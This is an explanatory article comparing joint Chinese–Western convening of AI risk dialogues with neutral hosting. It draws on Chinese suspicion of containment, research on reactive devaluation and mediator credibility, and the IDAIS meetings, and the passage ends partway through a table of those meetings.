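# Joint Chinese–Western convening of AI risk dialogues compared with neutral hosting

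## Why does it matter who calls a US–China meeting on AI risk?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people from both countries have met since at least 2023 to discuss the large-scale harm these systems could cause. They discuss AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, AI-driven attacks on infrastructure, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its makers can no longer stop or correct. Officials attend some of these meetings, and scientists and policy scholars attend others. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a China–US AI Dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

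Many people in China distrust the motives behind Western talk of AI risk. The suspicion of containment is the belief that an AI safety proposal is meant to slow or restrict China's development, or would do so whatever the motive. A Chinese scientist or official who believes this has good reason to stay away from a meeting on AI risk, or to attend and agree to nothing.

Organisers can respond in two main ways. They can share ownership, with Chinese and Western figures calling the meeting together or each government backing the other's resolution at the United Nations (UN). Or they can hand the meeting and its agenda to a third party, such as Singapore, Switzerland, a mediation organisation or the UN itself. Both approaches change the convener, the person or body that calls the dialogue in their own name and answers for its agenda. How much that can achieve depends on what a convener controls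 and what the Chinese critics object to.

### The jobs that "hosting" runs together

Hosting a dialogue involves at least nine jobs, and different people can do them.

| Function | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|
| Calling the meeting | Whether it happens, and what purpose the invitation gives |
| Paying | Whether there is a second meeting, and what conditions come with the money |
| Providing the place | Who gets a visa and who gets through the door |
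| Running the secretariat (the staff who raise money, invite participants, prepare papers and draft texts) | What people read beforehand, and what the first draft looks like |
| Choosing participants | Whose opinions stand for "the Chinese view" or "the Western view" |
| Setting the agenda | Which risks and which remedies people discuss |
| Chairing | Who speaks, and when the group counts as agreed |
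| Drafting in two languages | Whether the English and Chinese texts commit people to the same thing |
| Publishing and following up | Which version reaches the press, and whether anyone checks on promises later |

The jobs near the bottom of the table matter, even though they look clerical. After the September 2026 summit, the two governments used different names for its main result. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the two leaders had agreed on it, The Straits Times reported. Ordinary vocabulary causes trouble too. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that the Chinese policy term for "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.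 Everyone at a meeting could therefore accept a sentence promising "controllable AI" while understanding it differently.

Agenda control is the power to put items on the agenda, keep them off, and decide the wording of the result. It falls under more than one row of the table because the chair has some of it, and so does whoever writes the first draft.

In co-convening, Chinese and Western figures or bodies call a dialogue together, and each can refuse an agenda item or a text. The power to refuse is essential, because without it the Chinese side would be a convener in name only. In neutral hosting, a third party that is neither Chinese nor American calls the meeting and sets its agenda. A neutral venue is only a meeting place in a third country and doesn't determine who controls the agenda. None of these definitions specifies who pays or who employs the secretariat, so a co-convened dialogue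 could still depend on Western money and Western drafts.

"Neutral" here refers to the host's nationality, and a sceptic in Beijing may want more than that. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, for example, but they had no control over what guests said. A Chinese vice premier attended as Xi's envoy. US Vice President J.D. Vance used his speech to warn other governments against AI partnerships with "authoritarian regimes", and the United States declined to sign the joint statement, according to Republic World's *China Hits Back at Vance's 'Authoritarian AI' Warning* (2025).

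### Sydney as a venue, California as an organiser

A March 2026 dispute over the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI research conference, shows that where a meeting is held can matter less than who runs it. NeurIPS meets in Sydney in December 2026, but a California-based foundation runs it, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

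On 23 March the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned entities. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the link implied that those entities and their collaborators could not take part, and the database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Four days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, responded with a *Statement* (2026) that ended its funding for scholars who wanted to attend and redirected the money to conferences in China, or to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". CAST also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects. It accused the organisers of bringing "political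 hegemony" into academic exchange, as Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation went further, urging their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work with it, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The press called all of this a boycott, but CAST withdrew money and credit without forbidding anyone to attend. Its text still allowed the papers' academic influence to be recognized if Chinese societies evaluated them.

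NeurIPS then apologised. The organisers said they had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the law required of them, and blamed a miscommunication with their legal team. But US law forbids the foundation to provide "services", which would include peer review and publishing, to people and organisations on a narrower sanctions list, and NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still excludes them.

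Part of the dispute came from a mistake, and a research conference is not a risk dialogue, but the same mechanism would apply to one. American law affected who could take part in a meeting in Australia because the organization running it was American. A Chinese participant in a dialogue on AI risk would therefore have reason to ask where the secretariat is incorporated before asking where the meeting will be held.

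### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats sort dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 dialogues are between officials, Track 1.5 dialogues include both officials and unofficial experts, and Track 2 dialogues include only unofficial experts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four scientists from China and the West first convened in 2023, are Track 2.

Experts can speak more candidly than officials, but with less authority. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, put texts from both settings side by side. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union acknowledged "substantial risks" from misuse and from problems of control. The IDAIS scientists could go further because their signatures bound no government, and in 2024 they wrote of "catastrophic or even existential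 risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

When two governments talk directly, both own the talks more or less by definition, though they still have to choose a forum. In September 2026, China and the US discussed AI within their economic and trade consultations, for the first time under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Track 2 dialogue has no default owner, so an institute, foundation or group of friends has to start it, and the invited participants judge the meeting partly by who that is.

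### Chinese concern about the risk itself

Chinese suspicion of containment exists alongside concern about AI risk. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for statements on existential risk, alignment and general-purpose AI, and found many. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A national standards committee told providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. Because Wasil and Durgin were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that some senior people hold such views but cannot show how common they are. Xiao Qian, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in April 2025 for trust and cooperation between the two countries to address AI's "existential risks",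 according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that works on those risks.

Xi also spoke of "loss of control" in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Arcesati describes this in the DigiChina forum as Xi's first known mention of that danger in connection with AI specifically. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, suggests that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of large models as a distant matter while their own models lagged, and talk about it more now that those models are close to the frontier. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, in the sense that safety researchers do. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action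 will follow.

On 14 September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about an American call to slow AI down by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and added that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The two statements are consistent, because Guo accepted that the danger exists but objected to Americans defining the response to it.

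That objection consists of three claims: that the West chose the topics, that the remedies would bind China more than the United States, and that talk of safety comes with export controls and other restrictions. Chinese critics often make all three together, but they need to be considered separately because a new convener can do a lot about one of them and very little about another.

### "The West chose the topics"

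Chinese officials usually phrase this complaint as a call for equality. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in June 2026 that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and asked for an equal and non-discriminatory environment (China Daily, 2026). Xi's Shanghai keynote was titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). In *Beyond the AI race*, Xiao stresses an equal voice for developed and developing countries in shaping the rules, with the UN at the centre. A blunter commentary on the website China-US Focus accuses the West of building exclusive alliances and turning AI into a contest between blocs.

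A Chinese author would very likely write a different agenda from a Western one, because the two sides emphasise different topics. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (July 2026) contrasts China's approach with one that treats governance solely as "risk control", and calls for a balance of innovation, security and development. Wasil and Durgin found that Chinese statements gave much attention to equal access to AI across borders, and that Chinese standards listed content violating "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. Arcesati sees a similar gap in 2026 between an essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, which leaned towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement, and Western debates on AI safety, which emphasise existential risk from superintelligence.

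This claim is about control of the agenda, which the convener has, so changing the convener can address it directly. A Chinese co-convener can add access to technology to the programme, or remove an item that presupposes a Western answer. A neutral host can do the same on China's behalf if it wants to. Either arrangement works only if control of the programme actually shifts. If a Western secretariat has fixed the topics before the Chinese co-convener sees them, the complaint stands. Sharing control can also weaken the agenda. If both sides can add items, it grows until the catastrophic risks are one session among many. If both can refuse items, it may shrink to topics neither side objects to.

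### "The remedies would bind China more"

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down and wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. The essay was easy for Chinese critics to attack because he also warned in it of "grave danger" if China took the lead, and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands.

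The *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, replied with an editorial the next day. The newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development to widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing, according to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. As evidence, it cited the ban on chips and machinery, a crackdown on "distillation" (training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers), and tighter security around model weights (the parameters that encode a system's abilities). It said the real aim was to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang made the same point more plainly, saying that Amodei accepts that a slowdown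 would need China's cooperation and openly wants a larger American lead, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Whether a slowdown would bind China more depends on its design. A limit on how capable AI systems may become would stop the leading country first, so the follower could catch up. Trump took something like this view when he claimed that China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI. A limit on the speed of progress would preserve whatever gap exists when it starts. If export controls have widened the gap beforehand, the country behind has strong reason to refuse. The *Global Times* had a point about the sequence Amodei proposed, though that sequence was one executive's plan. Stan notes that China's commerce ministry treated a personal blog post as though it were White House policy, and Trump had rejected the idea of slowing down.

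Suspicion about motives adds to the distrust. Xiao noted in the *Global Times* coverage that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes Beijing analysts who look to balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives and politicians do, and who struggle to believe that anyone in Amodei's position means what he writes. She reports similar conclusions among Chinese engineers, who until recently thought of their American counterparts as colleagues with shared hopes. Her evidence about the engineers is one viral post by a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek and the approving comments around it. That is too little to generalise to the whole profession, but it suggests that the suspicion is more than an official line.

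Changing the convener only partly helps here. A Chinese co-convener can refuse a text that proposes a limit on speed but omits chips. A neutral host can insist that participants compare what each country would give up under each remedy. But neither change makes a one-sided remedy fair, and a fair one would still have to be adopted by people in governments and companies.

### "Safety talk comes with export controls"

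This claim concerns what the United States does outside the meeting. The day after Vance's Paris speech, Guo said that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. In April 2026, responding to American accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property, he urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao lists tighter export controls, investment screening and the addition of Chinese firms to the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, and says China sees these actions as efforts to contain its AI development. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Washington debate as being about keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. Xiao and the Fudan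 scholars work at leading universities, and Xiao is among those who call for cooperation on existential risk.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that the question from Beijing's side is what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to the computing power behind frontier AI.

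On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department placed new limits on remote use of some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the new limits, sat beside Trump at the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

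Changing the convener cannot answer this claim, because neither scientists who jointly call a meeting nor Singapore or the UN can lift an export control. Only Track 1 meetings include officials who can, and the new rules still arrived three days before those officials met in Shenzhen. Conveners can, however, let Chinese participants raise the controls openly, or pick subjects on which the controls matter less. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, made a case for the second option when the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents. He argued in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the countries need only admit that they share certain vulnerabilities for such a system, without first trusting each other's strategy.

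## Is a Chinese co-convener or a neutral host more believable?

A new convener can answer the complaint that the West chose the topics only if people in China believe that control of the agenda has moved. Nobody seems to have tested whom Chinese officials or scientists would believe about a meeting on AI risk. The closest evidence is older research in psychology on how people rate a proposal once they learn which side wrote it, and in game theory on when a listener should believe an adviser or mediator who has their own interests.

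### Whose name is on the proposal

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The best-known test is a street survey that the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues ran in the United States in the 1980s, described in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995). They asked people about a plan by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They told some people that the plan was Gorbachev's, others that it was President Ronald Reagan's, and others that it came from unnamed strategy analysts. Of those who thought it was Reagan's, 90% judged it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev.

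The plan's rating was therefore 36 percentage points higher when it was attributed to analysts instead of the adversary, and another 10 points higher when it was attributed to Reagan, the respondents' own president. At face value, this suggests that neutral hosting would capture most of the available gain. But the analysts had no visible stake in the plan, whereas a government that hosts an AI summit usually wants it to succeed. The best-rated version also carried Reagan's name alone, whereas a co-convened meeting always has more than one name on it.

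In a second study by the same group, students who wanted Stanford University to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa compared two compromises, an immediate sale of shares in a limited set of companies and a deadline for selling everything. When they thought the university was about to adopt the deadline, 85% called the immediate partial sale the bigger concession, compared with 69% when they expected neither compromise and 40% when they expected the partial sale. Each compromise appealed less when the university was about to grant it. A session on access to technology might likewise appeal less to Chinese guests if Western organisers offered it, and more if a Chinese co-convener had put it on the programme.

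Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested this in an ongoing conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written peace plan lower when told it was Palestinian than when told it came from their own government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. The third examined construal, meaning how readers interpret the terms of a proposal, as a possible reason for the effect. If the author's name changes how readers interpret a proposal, a suspicious reader could easily read a vague phrase such as "controllable AI" unfavorably.

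The second study also found that Jewish hawks, like Arabs, thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the time was relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary, while Jewish doves did not. So a compatriot's name on a proposal doesn't reassure everyone. People who think their own side's moderates give too much away may treat a moderate's proposal much as they would treat the enemy's, and security officials in Beijing could react that way to a Chinese scientist with many Western friends.

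No published experiment appears to have directly tested a proposal written jointly by both sides. The arms survey attributed each version to one author, and Maoz and colleagues compared one side's name with the other's. The closest is a study of news reports, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, in which Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had proposed. They rated it higher when the report said the Palestinians had rejected it than when it said they had accepted it. The author was Israeli both times, so the other side's approval alone was enough to lower the rating. A jointly signed statement on AI also shows the other side's approval. Among Chinese readers, the Chinese signature should help the statement and the Western signature should hurt it, but the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

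Neutral hosting avoids that problem, at least if the third party really writes the proposal. In *Why Negotiations Fail*, Mnookin (1993) lists reactive devaluation as one of four barriers to agreement and suggests that neutral third parties might help with each. For example, a mediator can present as their own an idea that either side would reject if the other proposed it. This is harder in an AI dialogue, where participants will often recognise a Western research group's vocabulary even when a mediator presents it.

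Reactive devaluation is partly a mistake and partly good sense. If you can't easily judge a proposal yourself, you have reason to be cautious when someone whose interests oppose yours likes it. By the same reasoning, you have reason to be confident when someone who shares your interests approves of it, and the case for a partisan messenger starts from this reasoning.

### Why a biased adviser can be worth more than a neutral one

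In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published *The Value of Biased Information*, a model of a decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice.

A decision maker leans towards one of two options and can consult an adviser who has studied both. The adviser can't pass on everything they know, so they only give a recommendation. An adviser who shares the decision maker's leaning will recommend the favoured option unless the evidence against it is strong, so their disagreement is strong evidence, much stronger than their agreement. Advice is only useful if it might change the decision. A person with a firm leaning won't change course because a neutral adviser mildly prefers the alternative, but they might if an adviser who shared their leaning recommends it.

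For example, suppose the evidence that a dialogue is safe for China is scored from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely. A neutral adviser recommends joining if the score is above 5, and a wary one only if it is above 8. The average score is then 7.5 when the neutral adviser recommends joining and 9 when the wary one does. An official who needs an average of at least 8 to join should therefore follow only the wary adviser's recommendation.

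Calvert concluded that a perfectly rational person may seek out like-minded sources, even when those sources are no easier to consult or better informed. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. She reasoned that leaders can learn about the harm a policy could do from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation, but not from a neutral adviser's. She also reasoned that leaders who must answer for foreign policy mistakes have particular reason to heed such a recommendation.

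For AI dialogues, this favours a Chinese co-convener known for criticising American motives, such as a scientist who has publicly attacked the export controls. An endorsement from such a critic would sway a doubtful official, but a scholar who has recommended every Western initiative of the past decade adds little by recommending another. The critic is also the person least likely to accept an invitation to co-convene.

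The wary adviser may also know less than the other side does. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Consulting both isn't always best. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful, and drop the informed one only when the bias has grown further. A Chinese official faces a similar choice if the people who know the most about the newest AI models work at American companies. Co-convening supplies both kinds of adviser, and the paper's model is a reason to doubt that having both is always better than having either one alone.

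### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Calvert's adviser has one listener, but a mediator deals with two parties and is usually advised to favour neither. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2002; journal version 2003) that this neutrality can make the mediator useless.

He starts from two episodes. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who had admitted to sympathy for the British, tried to convince the junta that Britain would fight to get them back. Haig was telling the truth. He sent an emissary to repeat it to the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, who answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In the second episode, Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia. When its envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milosevic in 1999 that NATO was preparing a ground invasion of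 Kosovo, Milosevic gave way.

The model behind this has two governments. The first holds something it wants to keep without fighting, as Argentina did once it had the Falklands. The second may be willing to fight for it. The first decides how much to offer and wants to concede as little as it safely can. A mediator with some evidence about whether the second would fight reports to the first.

In Kydd's numerical example, the first government initially sees a 50% chance that its opponent is unwilling to fight. The mediator's evidence is right 60% of the time. If the government believes the mediator, a report that the opponent is unwilling raises that chance to 60%, and a report that it is willing lowers it to 40%. With his example values, Kydd's formulas give a demand of 0.50 of the prize after the government hears that the opponent won't fight, and 0.42 after it hears that the opponent will.

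A mediator might have evidence suggesting that the opponent won't fight. If she reports this truthfully, the government demands more, and she puts the probability of war at 20%. If she says the opponent will fight, the government demands less, and the probability is about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore lie. The government knows she would say the opponent will fight whatever her evidence, so it learns nothing when she does.

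A mediator who also wants the first government to do well has a reason to tell the truth, since she gains when it demands more from an opponent who will give in. Kydd measures the mediator's bias on a scale where 0 means she doesn't care who gets the prize and 1 means she values the first government's share as much as it does. With the same example values, a mediator is credible only if her bias is between about 0.78 and 1.38, which means her preferences are close to the government's. Below that range she would lie to keep the peace, and above it she would urge the government to demand more even when it should settle.

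Like the neutral mediator in Kydd's model, a host who wants above all for the meeting to take place has a motive to assure Beijing that the agenda is harmless, whatever the host privately thinks. A Chinese co-convener who would be worse off if China fell behind has less reason to give a false assurance. The model also explains why Western organisers might want a partner who favours China. In 1999, NATO looked for a mediator biased against it because only such a mediator could convince Milosevic.

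However, Kydd finds that a credible mediator can make war more likely in some disputes by encouraging a government to hold out when it would otherwise have conceded. If Milosevic could believe Chernomyrdin about an invasion, he could also have believed him had Chernomyrdin said that NATO was bluffing. Similarly, a co-convener whom Beijing believes could persuade it to stay away from a dialogue.

The historical evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Milosevic had been under three months of worsening bombardment when Chernomyrdin reached him, and Galtieri had not, so they had very different reasons to believe a warning. Kydd also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of international crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the challenger did worse when it was allied with the mediator. This fits the idea that leaders listen to their friends, but Gelpi attributed it to allies' power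 to restrain each other. A computer scientist who convenes a dialogue lacks that power because they have no alliance to withdraw.

### The case for a neutral messenger

Other political scientists dispute the conclusion. Robert Rauchhaus argued in 2006, also using formal models, that unbiased mediators can have good reason to share information honestly, and that impartiality is generally better than bias in a mediator. Kydd accepts that an unbiased mediator could be credible if she needs to protect a reputation for honesty, for example to be hired again. But he thinks it is difficult to catch her lying, because if a government lowers its demand and no war follows, nobody learns whether the opponent would have accepted the higher one.

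Kydd (2006) models how a mediator can build trust between two parties, whereas his earlier model covered how a mediator could warn one party that its opponent would fight. In a single encounter, a mediator who is biased towards one side or wants only cooperation is ineffective. A credible mediator cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it, and isn't too averse to conflict. A reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

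Kydd's later model may be the better guide to AI dialogues, because the suspicion of containment stems largely from mistrust. The model implies that a purely Chinese convener would fail for the same reason as a purely American one, and that a host who only wants everybody to get along would fail too. A government with its own stake in AI safety and in access to chips, but no interest in seeing either power win, comes closer to what he describes. Singapore and other middle powers that worry about both accidents and exclusion might qualify. A pair of conveners, one from each side, might also work. Kydd's paper concerns a single mediator, so it doesn't show that a pair would succeed, but each convener could vouch for the agenda to the audience that already trusts them.

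Evidence from real mediation is mixed. Isak Svensson found in 2009 that biased mediators in civil wars were more likely to produce agreements with detailed institutional provisions, such as power-sharing and security guarantees. He argued that neutral mediators are mainly there to end the fighting, so they hurry towards a deal at the expense of its quality. A dialogue host who needs a communiqué by the end of the meeting is under similar pressure to hurry.

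Bernd Beber objected in 2012 that such comparisons suffer from selection effects. Mediators and warring parties choose each other, so the two kinds of mediator may not face equally difficult conflicts. If biased mediators tend to appear where a settlement is already within reach, they will seem more effective than they are. The problem would be at least as bad with AI dialogues, because there are few of them and a Chinese institution can decline any invitation it dislikes. Counting the statements each design has produced can't by itself show which design made Chinese participants more willing to sign.

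### Where the comparison with war breaks down

In a military dispute, each side knows whether it would really fight but may hide this from the other and from the mediator. AI dialogues are partly about questions nobody can answer for sure, such as how likely a future system is to escape control. Kydd allows that neutral mediators may do well on such questions, as experts who tell both sides about the likely effects of an agreement. A competent Swiss or Singaporean panel may therefore be as believable as a Chinese one on the technical risk. But a Chinese listener also has to judge what the Western participants intend to do with the result, and they may hide their motives.

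A host also has less reason to lie than Kydd's neutral mediator, who lies to prevent a war. A host who loses a summit loses only some prestige and perhaps some funding, and repeated meetings can offset the temptation to lie. If a host promises that a dialogue won't feed into trade restrictions and an American agency then quotes its report in support of one, Chinese participants will see that the promise failed and remember it. Participants often can't check a mediator's warning about war in this way.

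Kydd's mediator can't choose the two governments, whereas a convener picks the participants. In a war, only one or two leaders need persuading, but a dialogue among scientists has to satisfy the scientists, the universities that approve their travel and the officials who read the statement afterwards. Each of these groups may trust a different messenger. Zhang's account of Chinese engineers who came to doubt their American counterparts suggests that the scientists' trust can't be assumed either.

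Kydd argues that a mediator needs her own information. If she only repeats what the parties have told her, she adds nothing, because each party has the same incentive to mislead her as to mislead the other side. This applies fairly readily to conveners, who need to have seen the donors' conditions, the early drafts and the topics that were cut. A famous scientist who lends their name in the final week knows little more about the agenda than the official deciding whether to trust it.

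### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to compare these arguments numerically. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

A Chinese official gives a probability of 60% to the idea that a proposed agenda serves containment, and 40% to the idea that it is harmless. She then learns that the convener has endorsed it. Her new belief depends on how often that convener would endorse each kind of agenda:

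P(containment | endorsed) = 0.6 × a / (0.6 × a + 0.4 × b)

Here *a* is the probability that the convener would endorse an agenda that serves containment, and *b* is the probability that they would endorse a harmless one.

She starts with a 60% probability that the agenda is containment. She thinks a Chinese co-convener would endorse a containment agenda with a probability of 0.2 and a harmless one with a probability of 0.8, so its endorsement lowers her estimate to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%. She thinks a neutral host is keener to hold the meeting and would accept the two kinds of agenda with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, so its acceptance lowers her estimate only to about 54%. If she suspects that the Chinese co-convener is under Western influence and puts its probabilities at 0.6 and 0.8, its endorsement lowers her estimate only to about 53%.

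| Convener | Endorses a containment agenda | Endorses a harmless agenda | Her belief after an endorsement | Her belief after a refusal | How often she expects an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese co-convener | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27% | 86% | 44% |
| Neutral host | 0.7 | 0.9 | 54% | 82% | 78% |
| Co-convener under suspected Western influence | 0.6 | 0.8 | 53% | 75% | 68% |

The official's suspicion falls by more than half in the first case and barely moves in the other two. The size of the drop depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, and nationality matters only because she assumes that a Chinese figure has more reason to reject a bad agenda. A neutral host with a record of rejecting bad agendas could earn similar trust. If she thought the host would accept only 30% of containment agendas and 90% of harmless ones, her suspicion would fall to 33%.

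The last column shows that the demanding co-convener endorses fewer than half of the agendas, while the neutral host endorses more than three-quarters. Her belief, averaged over endorsements and refusals, stays at 60% in every row, as Bayes' rule requires. So a convener who only approves or rejects agendas can't lower her suspicion on average. They can only help her tell the good agendas from the bad, and some meetings won't take place as a result. A co-convener who helps write the agenda can do more, because a larger share of the agendas would be harmless and she could start from a figure below 60%.

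The example leaves out the reactions that the psychologists found. A real official may dislike a text for its Western signatures even after allowing for everything they imply about its contents. She may also disagree with a colleague about the same endorsement. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that, in a model of rational voters, some can think better of a candidate after hearing something bad about them, so this reaction need not be a sign of motivated reasoning. Similarly, if an official believed that a co-convener was so close to Western funders that he would endorse 80% of containment agendas but only 60% of harmless ones, his endorsement would raise her suspicion that an agenda was about containment from 60% to 67%.

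### The power to refuse, and trust at home

The example gives two conditions for a Chinese co-convener to be more believable than a neutral host.

The co-convener must be able to refuse an agenda. Someone who has to approve whatever the secretariat sends would endorse both kinds of agenda with probability 1, so the official's estimate would stay at 60%. A right of refusal on paper isn't enough if the co-convener would lose their research money by using it. Chinese officials also have to know that the power is real, which is difficult because organisers usually keep disputes over the agenda private. A co-convener can tell a ministry in confidence which topics they struck out, but the public can only look for indirect evidence, such as the absence of a subject that Western groups always raise.

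The co-convener must also be trusted at home. The influenced co-convener in the table refuses containment agendas twice as often as harmless ones but still does no better than a neutral host, because the official doesn't expect the co-convener to refuse often enough. A long career in China helps, as does the kind of standing Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang bring to IDAIS. But the example of the Israeli hawks who distrusted their own government's proposal suggests that even an honest, thoroughly Chinese co-convener can fail to convince the most suspicious officials.

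The two conditions can conflict. A Chinese co-convener may need to be close to the state to be trusted in Beijing, and someone that close may be free to refuse a Western draft but not to refuse the Chinese government. Western officials will then learn little from a signature that the person may not have been free to withhold. The Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov faced this doubt when he and an American led a physicians' campaign against nuclear war. Western officials would need a Western co-convener whom they trust to say no.

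## How do the dialogues convened by Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang work?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the clearest example of joint convening by Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting in October 2023. Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Each side supplied two conveners, but how evenly they share control depends on who runs the secretariat, who writes the first draft, and whether Yao and Zhang can refuse a text.

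At the dialogues, scientists and governance experts meet for a few days, agree on a statement and sign it as individuals. At three of the five meetings so far, they also took the statement to officials or other policymakers. The dialogues follow the model of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

### The five meetings

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does AI safety research, organised the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which began as a FAR.AI project, has organised the rest. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, covers the first four meetings. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, covers the fifth.

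| Meeting | Organiser and partners | Topic | Main demands | Meeting with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, with Russell's research centre at Berkeley (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation | Risks from advanced AI | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, a third of AI research spending on safety | None reported |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | SAIF, with the Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines | Five limits on what AI systems may do, enforced partly through access to markets | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
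| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | SAIF, with the Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, research on verification | Policymakers and a former president of Ireland |
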